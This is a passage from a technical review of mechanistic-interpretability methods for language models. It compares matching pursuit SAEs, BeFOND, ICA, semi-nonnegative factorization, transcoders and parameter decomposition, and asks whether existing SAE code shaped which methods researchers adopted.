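The best-known attempt to build a solver into an SAE is the matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE). It uses the same dictionary for encoding and decoding, so it has about half as many parameters as an ordinary SAE of the same width, and gradient descent trains the dictionary through the matching pursuit steps. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) first examined it on images of handwritten digits. The first steps tended to choose directions that looked like whole digits, and later steps added pen strokes. With ten active latents, MP-SAEs kept improving as the dictionary grew, while ordinary SAEs levelled off.

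Costa and colleagues argue that one-pass encoders favour dictionaries whose directions are nearly perpendicular, because overlapping directions activate each other's latents. Matching pursuit can tolerate more overlap. In their tests, the directions in MP-SAE dictionaries overlapped more overall than those in other SAEs, but the directions chosen for any one input overlapped less.

The team's longer paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), applies this argument to hierarchies of concepts. Earlier research had found that the direction for a general concept tends to be perpendicular to the directions for its more specific versions, while those specific directions may overlap. Matching pursuit suits this arrangement because each time it chooses a direction, the residual it leaves is perpendicular to that direction.

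They tested the idea on an artificial tree of 20 concepts, in which three of the 11 general concepts had three specific versions each. When the overlap between concepts was low, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged specific concepts with general ones. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels separate but distorted the relations between concepts on the same level. Only MP-SAEs recovered both the separate levels and the relations within them. When the overlap was high, MP-SAEs also lost part of the structure.

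On four vision models, MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better than the alternatives at similar sparsity. In CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, they also learned more latents that respond to both, while ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate latents for each. Users can also change the number of steps after training, and each extra step lowers the error or leaves it the same, whereas raising k after training can make a TopK SAE worse.

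*From Flat to Hierarchical* describes MP-SAEs as a tool for representations with this kind of structure and warns that they may suit other kinds poorly. Its main experiments used artificial data and vision models, so they don't show how well the method works on language models.

### Matching pursuit on a language model

Chanin tested this in December 2025, shortly after SAELens gained a matching pursuit trainer. The SAEs had 32,000 latents and were trained on 300 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Chanin compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that had the same L0, about 85 or 265.

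MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction in every case, and none of their latents died, even without an auxiliary loss. But they were clearly worse than the other SAEs at predicting labels from one latent or from 16, across more than 140 datasets, and had more feature absorption. Chanin described the test, which involved only a few SAEs, as less than rigorous, but concluded that people who want to interpret language models should try other variants first.

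The absorption result is surprising because the argument for MP-SAEs is that they handle hierarchies well. A possible reason is that explaining away can suppress the wrong latent. Suppose the direction for the word "short" includes part of the direction for "starts with S". Matching pursuit chooses "short" first because it fits best, and subtracting it also removes the part of the input that would have activated the general latent. Training favors such mixed directions because they capture in one step what would otherwise take two. The artificial tree in *From Flat to Hierarchical* was much smaller than the hierarchies in a language model, and this problem may be harder to avoid at scale.

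Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later used SynthSAEBench's artificial data to find another reason for the mismatch between reconstruction and feature quality. They kept the number of features the same and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more, which creates what they call superposition noise. As the overlap increased, MP-SAEs explained more of the variance in the activations, but their MCC and F1 scores fell. Every other variant explained less of the variance.

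They concluded that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps to reduce the error without learning the true features. Random directions illustrate how this could happen. In 768 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with any given residual, so subtracting it removes nearly 2% of the residual's squared length. In 256 dimensions, the similarity is about 0.23 and the reduction about 5%. A solver that always takes the best remaining match can collect many of these small gains even if none of them corresponds to a feature that is present.

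This partly supports Bricken and colleagues' worry that iterative methods might be too strong. The solver here exploited chance matches rather than features the language model cannot access, but in both cases a more powerful search lowers the error without improving the interpretation.

### A solver that beat ordinary SAEs

The strongest result in favour of iterative inference came in October 2026, when Vafaii and colleagues introduced BeFOND, a method with no encoder. BeFOND treats each feature as either present or absent and estimates the probability that it is present over repeated steps, in which overlapping latents suppress one another. Dictionary directions that are rarely active normally get little training, so BeFOND scales up their updates.

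The researchers compared it with other methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of up to 524,288 latents. At that width, they found:

| Method | Training tokens | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| One-pass SAEs trained for the comparison | 50 million | 0.774 (Matryoshka) | 0.748 (BatchTopK) |
| Gemma Scope, JumpReLU | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
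| Another iterative method | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

These tests are among the few that held up in Chanin's audit, and the differences are much larger than the noise reported there for RAVEL. The lead in probing is smaller, and the methods scored closer together with five latents. RAVEL tests edits to the language model's answers, so BeFOND's good score is evidence that a solver can find features the model does use.

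Training the one-pass SAEs on more data would probably not have closed the gap. Fifty million tokens is very little for such a wide SAE, but Gemma Scope was trained on 160 times as much data and scored only slightly higher on RAVEL than the BatchTopK SAE.

It is less clear that the iteration itself caused the improvement. The other iterative method in the table learned its dictionary with Adam, the usual optimizer for SAEs, and did worse than the one-pass SAEs on both tests. This fits Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding that the dictionary matters more than the solver. BeFOND also takes more compute to run because it repeats its steps, and no other team has yet published a test of it.

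Some of the same people worked on both sides of this question. David Klindt co-wrote the BeFOND paper and the papers by O'Neill and Barin-Pacela. Thomas Fel, who co-wrote the MP-SAE papers, also co-wrote the BeFOND paper. So did Chanin, whose advice against MP-SAEs therefore doesn't seem to come from a general dislike of solvers.

### Whether missing code caused the neglect

Basic code for sparse coding existed long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Scikit-learn, a general Python package for machine learning, includes dictionary learning with a solver. O'Neill and colleagues used it on their small artificial dataset, where it clearly outperformed their own simple versions of an SAE and sparse coding. A researcher could have run a similar comparison in 2023 on a small sample of activations.

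Two of the SAE libraries also include sparse coding solvers. The dictionary_learning library implements gradient pursuit, which finds codes for a finished dictionary but doesn't learn a new one. This solver therefore supports only the kind of experiment that has shown the least benefit. Overcomplete includes a version of matching pursuit with a fixed number of steps, but its developers intended the library for vision models.

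Until DB-KSVD in 2025, researchers lacked code that could learn a dictionary with a solver from millions of language model activations. DB-KSVD is written in Julia, while the main SAE libraries use Python, and SAELens added matching pursuit only at the end of 2025. The missing code was a real obstacle during the shift of 2024, because a small team that wanted to train with a solver at full scale would have had to write most of the code itself.

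The amount of computation was another obstacle. Each step of matching pursuit takes about as much computation as the entire encoder of an ordinary SAE, and the steps have to run in order, which is inefficient on graphics processors. In Chanin's test, MP-SAEs took about 24 hours to train on an H100, a fast data-centre chip, against about two hours for the comparison SAEs. At the same rate, training on a billion tokens would take 80 hours instead of about seven. Without a limit on the number of steps, training in the test could take more than 100 hours. The extra computation is also needed whenever somebody uses the finished SAE.

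Better code could shorten training. A version with exactly 85 steps per input trained more than three times as fast as the standard one, with slightly better reconstruction. SAELens also recomputes every dot product at each step, which DB-KSVD avoids. With 32,768 latents, 85 steps and a batch of 4,096 tokens, the DB-KSVD method would need about a ninth as many large multiplications, even if it recalculated the overlaps between latents after every training step. The real saving would be smaller because training involves other work.

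The available tests also favoured one-pass encoders. Chanin couldn't run SCR and TPP on MP-SAEs in a reasonable time, because both tests rely on fast encoding. Leask and colleagues questioned whether automated benchmarks designed for SAEs assess other methods fairly. Missing SCR and TPP scores matter less now that Chanin has advised against both tests, but in 2025 a new method without them would have looked incomplete beside the SAEs in the main benchmark.

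The results since 2025 suggest that researchers lost little by not having the code earlier. DB-KSVD only matched SAEs, ITDA needed less compute but did worse on Gemma, and MP-SAEs improved reconstruction but made the latents less useful. A good K-SVD trainer in 2023 would probably have produced dictionaries about as good as the ones researchers already had.

BeFOND is the main reason for doubt. It relies on a learning rule that its inventors introduced in 2026, so nobody could have taken that rule from an older package. Easier tools might have drawn more people to work on solvers and led to such a method sooner, but the evidence can't show whether they would have.

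## Decompositions other than sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding solvers have the same goal as an SAE, but other methods are designed to find directions with unusual statistics, group neurons, predict a layer's output from its input, or decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. These methods also differ in how much existing code researchers could reuse, so comparing how widely they were adopted gives a rough test of how much code mattered.

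### Principal and independent component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Most statistics packages include it. *RAVEL* (2024), which introduced the test of edited facts that SAEBench later used, took its PCA code from scikit-learn but had to train its own SAE.

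PCA is poorly suited to superposition. If a language model represents two concepts by directions 60 degrees apart, PCA can't return both, because its directions are always perpendicular. It also can't return more directions than the activation vector has entries.

PCA reconstructs activations poorly when it can use only a few components. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared PCA with TopK SAEs on nine language models, allowing 64 coefficients per token in addition to the first principal component. Even when PCA used the 64 largest coefficients for each token, it left 1.5 to 2.6 times as much variance unexplained as the SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, PCA left 43% of the variance unexplained and the SAE left 21%.

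Independent component analysis (ICA) uses a different criterion. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions along which the values look least like a bell curve. One measure of this is excess kurtosis:

κ = average of (s − s̄)⁴ / (average of (s − s̄)²)² − 3

Here s is the activation's value along the direction and s̄ is its average. A bell curve has κ = 0. For a feature that is off for 99% of tokens and has the same strength on the rest, κ is about 95, so a search for high kurtosis tends to find sparse features without a sparsity penalty.

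PCA and ICA served mainly as baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compared them with SAEs on automated interpretability and found the SAE features easier to interpret. ICA converged so slowly that the team ran it on only about 4 million residual stream activations, less data than they used for the other methods. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) cited the 2023 paper and one other as their reason for not testing PCA and ICA.

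That early result may have depended on the code. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that the 2023 comparison ran scikit-learn's ICA program on a CPU, and that such off-the-shelf programs often fail on language model activations. In the paper's test with a million activations per layer, the standard method converged on only 2 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers.

Liu and Han made three changes. They scaled every activation vector to length one, so that a few huge vectors no longer dominated the fit. They accepted a layer once 95% of its components had settled, and if a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. Scaling alone raised the number of accepted layers to 8, and adding the more lenient acceptance rule raised it to 10.

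On sparse probing, the resulting components did about as well as public SAEs for three language models, and better than PCA and ITDA. They also beat the SAEs on TPP when the test removed few components, though Liu and Han acknowledge doubts about that metric. Human experts gave confident labels to 127 of 150 randomly chosen components, and a second expert fully supported 121 of those labels. The audit included no SAE latents for comparison, and 54 of the components responded mainly to particular words, which are the easiest patterns to label.

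Even with better code, ICA's main limitation is that the standard method, like PCA, returns at most one component per dimension. That is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B, while the Gemma Scope SAE in the comparison had about 16,000 latents. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a first step that takes little compute and helps researchers decide where an SAE is worth training. They published their code and fitted components in June 2026, so it is too early to judge whether others will follow that advice.

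ICA had public code throughout this period, but it worked badly on the relevant data. As with JumpReLU, researchers could easily have mistaken a problem with the implementation for a weakness of the method.

### Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization

Shafran and colleagues decompose the neurons inside an MLP. Each neuron adds its own direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so a group of neurons that often fire together also has a combined direction. To find such groups, the team records the neurons' activations on n tokens as the columns of a matrix A and approximates it as a product:

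A ≈ ZY, with every entry of Y at zero or above

Each column of Z is a feature, meaning a weighted group of neurons. Each column of Y gives the strength of every feature on one token. Ordinary NMF also requires A and Z to have no negative entries. Barez and colleagues point out that this doesn't suit neural network activations, and semi-NMF drops the requirement.

The algorithm alternates between solving for the best Z with Y fixed and multiplying the entries of Y by correction factors that keep them nonnegative. It also sets all but the largest entries in each column of Z to zero. This limits the number of neurons in a feature, whereas an SAE limits the number of latents active on a token.

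One experiment on GPT-2 Large used the features for the seven days of the week. Amplifying the neurons that all seven features shared raised the model's score for every day by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found only in the Sunday feature raised Sunday's score by 2.6 and lowered the scores of the other six days. The method therefore found both a general group of neurons and more specific groups.

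The main comparison with SAEs tested steering, which means amplifying a feature to change what the model writes. For each feature, Shafran and colleagues generated 112 continuations of "I think that" at various strengths. They had a language model grade each one on fluency and how well it expressed the feature's concept, then kept the best result. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, their features beat those of Llama Scope and Gemma Scope at every layer tested. Their features also often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. They detected concepts about as well as the public SAEs did.

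The steering comparison probably favoured the new method. The team used all 100 features from each factorization but a random 100 from each public SAE. A factorization limited to 100 features has to find broad, common patterns, while a random latent from a large SAE may respond to something narrow and hard to express in a short text. The team also trained SAEs with only 100 latents on the same data, and these did worse too, but they were far smaller than the sizes at which SAEs usually work.

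Nobody knows whether the advantage would hold with more features, because the experiments used at most 400. Y has an entry for every combination of feature and token. With a million tokens at 32-bit precision, it takes 0.4 gigabytes for 100 features and about 66 gigabytes for 16,384. An SAE doesn't have to store its latents, because its encoder can recompute them. Shafran and colleagues say that larger factorizations would require more engineering, which they left for future work.

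They released their code with the paper in June 2025. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described large-scale comparisons with SAEs as limited. Another team had already applied a similar factorization to the language model BERT in 2021, two years before SAEs became popular.

### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to predict an MLP's output from its input, with this loss:

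loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The transcoder loss is the L1 SAE loss with MLP(x) in place of x as the target. A programmer can turn an SAE trainer into a transcoder trainer by loading MLP(x) as well as x and comparing the model's output with MLP(x).

The purpose is to trace how features in one layer affect features in later layers. With SAEs, an effect that passes through an MLP depends on thousands of neurons, whose behaviour changes with the input. With transcoders, latent i in an earlier layer contributes directly to the pre-activation of latent j in a later one by

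fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the earlier latent's decoder direction and eⱼ is the later latent's encoder direction. Only fᵢ depends on the input. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 2 adds 1 to the later latent and an activation of 6 adds 3. Researchers can therefore list the strongest connections from the weights alone, though the method treats the model's attention patterns as fixed.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by trying to work out what a latent responds to without reading the text that activates it. In one case they traced its connections back to semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets. They guessed that it fires on semicolons in academic citations, then read the text and found they were right.

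On standard measures, transcoders did about as well as SAEs. The team rated 50 latents of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, and found a clear meaning for 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents. That difference could easily be due to chance. Among the interpretable latents, 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder responded to a single token regardless of context.

In three language models, transcoders harmed predictions no more than SAEs did at the same L0, and sometimes less. The learning rate was tuned only for transcoders, so the SAEs may have been at a disadvantage.

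Existing SAE code clearly helped Dunefsky and colleagues, who list SAELens among the software they used and thank Joseph Bloom for advice on using and extending it. But dictionary_learning had supported the same idea since 2023 under the name "MLP stretchers", and Anthropic had proposed it in January 2024. Dunefsky and colleagues note that neither group had explored it in detail. Working code had therefore been available for months without attracting much interest, and what they added in June 2024 was to show what the method was good for.

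Other teams then adopted transcoders, including those behind sparsify and Llama Scope. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applied them to a model trained on biological data, with the same L1 loss. The paper gives a scientific reason for choosing transcoders over SAEs, namely that their connections hold across inputs, which helps in studying circuits.

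### Parameter decomposition

If training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, researchers could look for them there. This is the motivation for parameter decomposition, according to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) in January of that year. It splits a network's weights into components that meet three conditions:

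- They add up to the original weights.
- A few of them are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- Each is simple, meaning that it involves few weight matrices and has low rank.

For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much every component matters and runs the network with only the top k.

The paper tested APD on three toy networks. Larger ones would have been impractical because every component is as large as the whole network, so splitting a model of 67 million parameters into 1,000 components would require 67 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) adds that APD found the right mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings.

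Their own method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each the product of a column and a row. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 entries, one piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. SPD also replaces the top-k rule with a learned estimate g, between 0 and 1, of how much the current input needs each piece. During training, it multiplies every piece by a random mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn at random between 0 and 1

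The mask leaves a piece with g = 1 unchanged, but can multiply a piece with g = 0 by any number from 0 to 1. The masked network has to give the same output as the original, and a penalty pushes every g towards zero. A piece can therefore get a low g only if the network works equally well with or without it.

SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks used to test APD and in two harder ones. One reader of the forum post *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argued that if a matrix handles more features than its larger dimension, SPD can't separate them, because its pieces must add up to the matrix. Results from a few well-understood toy networks can't show whether this matters in a language model.

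In May 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) extended the method to a complete language model with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Besides using random masks, VPD searches for the permitted masks that do the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand them. The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces overall and an average of 205 per token.

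The team mainly compared VPD with BatchTopK transcoders, both ordinary ones and cross-layer ones, whose latents write to several layers. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. At the same sparsity, VPD worsened them less under three ways of counting active parts. But VPD was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained on each layer's output. When Braun and colleagues trained all the methods on the same objective, VPD's advantage disappeared, although it still performed better when tested on a different objective from the one used in training. Once the team had filtered out VPD's weakly important pieces, the rest were about as easy to interpret as the ordinary transcoders' latents.

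VPD has two advantages that this comparison doesn't measure. It can decompose attention layers, where SAEs and transcoders have worked poorly, and the team used it to find computations spread over several attention heads. It also seems to avoid splitting one feature into many. When the team varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, VPD used about the same number of them, while larger transcoders used more latents.

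Its account of the model is still incomplete. With only the pieces it identifies as important, the model predicts about as well as the original did after 8–12% of its training. Masks found by a longer search also do much more damage. The KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's, which is zero when they are identical, is 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160.

One example also raises doubts about circuits found by other methods. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Using only six pieces raised this to 90%, so those six seemed to explain the prediction. But when the team chose damaging masks for the remaining pieces, the probability fell below 0.05%, which showed that the six pieces left out much of the computation. A circuit trained to withstand such masks needed 150 pieces.

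Researchers couldn't adapt an SAE trainer for parameter decomposition, because the method has to run and differentiate through the whole model while masking its weights. The teams behind SPD and VPD each released a library, and others have built on both. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* extended SPD to small transformers, and *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* groups SPD's pieces across layers. A hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, reused the released VPD model and retrained individual pieces, including one that responds to German.

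In their forum post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, VPD's developers say the approach is more or less ready for models that people care about. This is still a prediction, because their test model is less than a thirtieth the size of Gemma 2 2B.

### Whether closeness to SAE code predicts use

| Method | Code available for reuse | Main comparison | Signs of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Mature general packages | Much worse reconstruction than SAEs | Mostly a baseline |
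| ICA | General packages that often failed; better code from June 2026 | Similar to SAEs in sparse probing | Mostly a baseline |
| Semi-nonnegative factorization | Own code from June 2025 | Better steering than SAEs, with few features | Little so far |
| Transcoders | SAE trainers with small changes | About equal to SAEs | A public library, a large release and work in biology |
| Parameter decomposition | New libraries from 2025 and 2026 | About equal to transcoders under matched training | Several follow-up projects |

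A method's similarity to existing SAE code predicts its adoption better than its reported results do. Shafran and colleagues reported the clearest improvement over public SAEs, yet few others seem to have used their method. Transcoders only matched SAEs on the usual measures but spread much further. This evidence comes from examples of use rather than counts, but the difference in adoption between the two methods is large.

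No method in the table is easier to run than PCA, which shows that ease of running isn't what matters. A method close to an SAE can reuse more than the training code. Transcoders could adopt TopK and BatchTopK as soon as those existed, and researchers could measure and inspect transcoder latents with methods designed for SAEs. Liu and Han, by contrast, had to build their own browser for ICA components and split each component into a positive and a negative half before SAEBench could score it.

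The methods' limits also explain much of the pattern. PCA and ICA return fewer directions than the number of features the superposition hypothesis predicts, and nobody has shown that semi-nonnegative factorization works with thousands of features. Supervised probes are easy to code and have often beaten SAEs on classification, but they need labels, so they can't replace a decomposition. Researchers who wanted a large list of features without labelling data had good reasons to pass over all four methods, whatever code was available.

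Transcoders and parameter decomposition also show how a model computes its features, which SAEs don't. This may explain their use better than shared code does. Parameter decomposition attracted follow-up work within about a year, even though it required new software and was slow to be applied to real language models. But Goodfire's researchers developed SPD and VPD and maintain the libraries, so the interest may partly reflect the company's effort.

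Transcoders had a year's head start on semi-nonnegative factorization, which makes the two harder to compare. Five methods are also too few to separate the effect of familiar code from that of a new purpose. Gated and p-anneal SAEs provide weak evidence that familiar code isn't enough by itself, since they were even closer to existing SAE code than transcoders were, but offered no new use and were adopted by few people.
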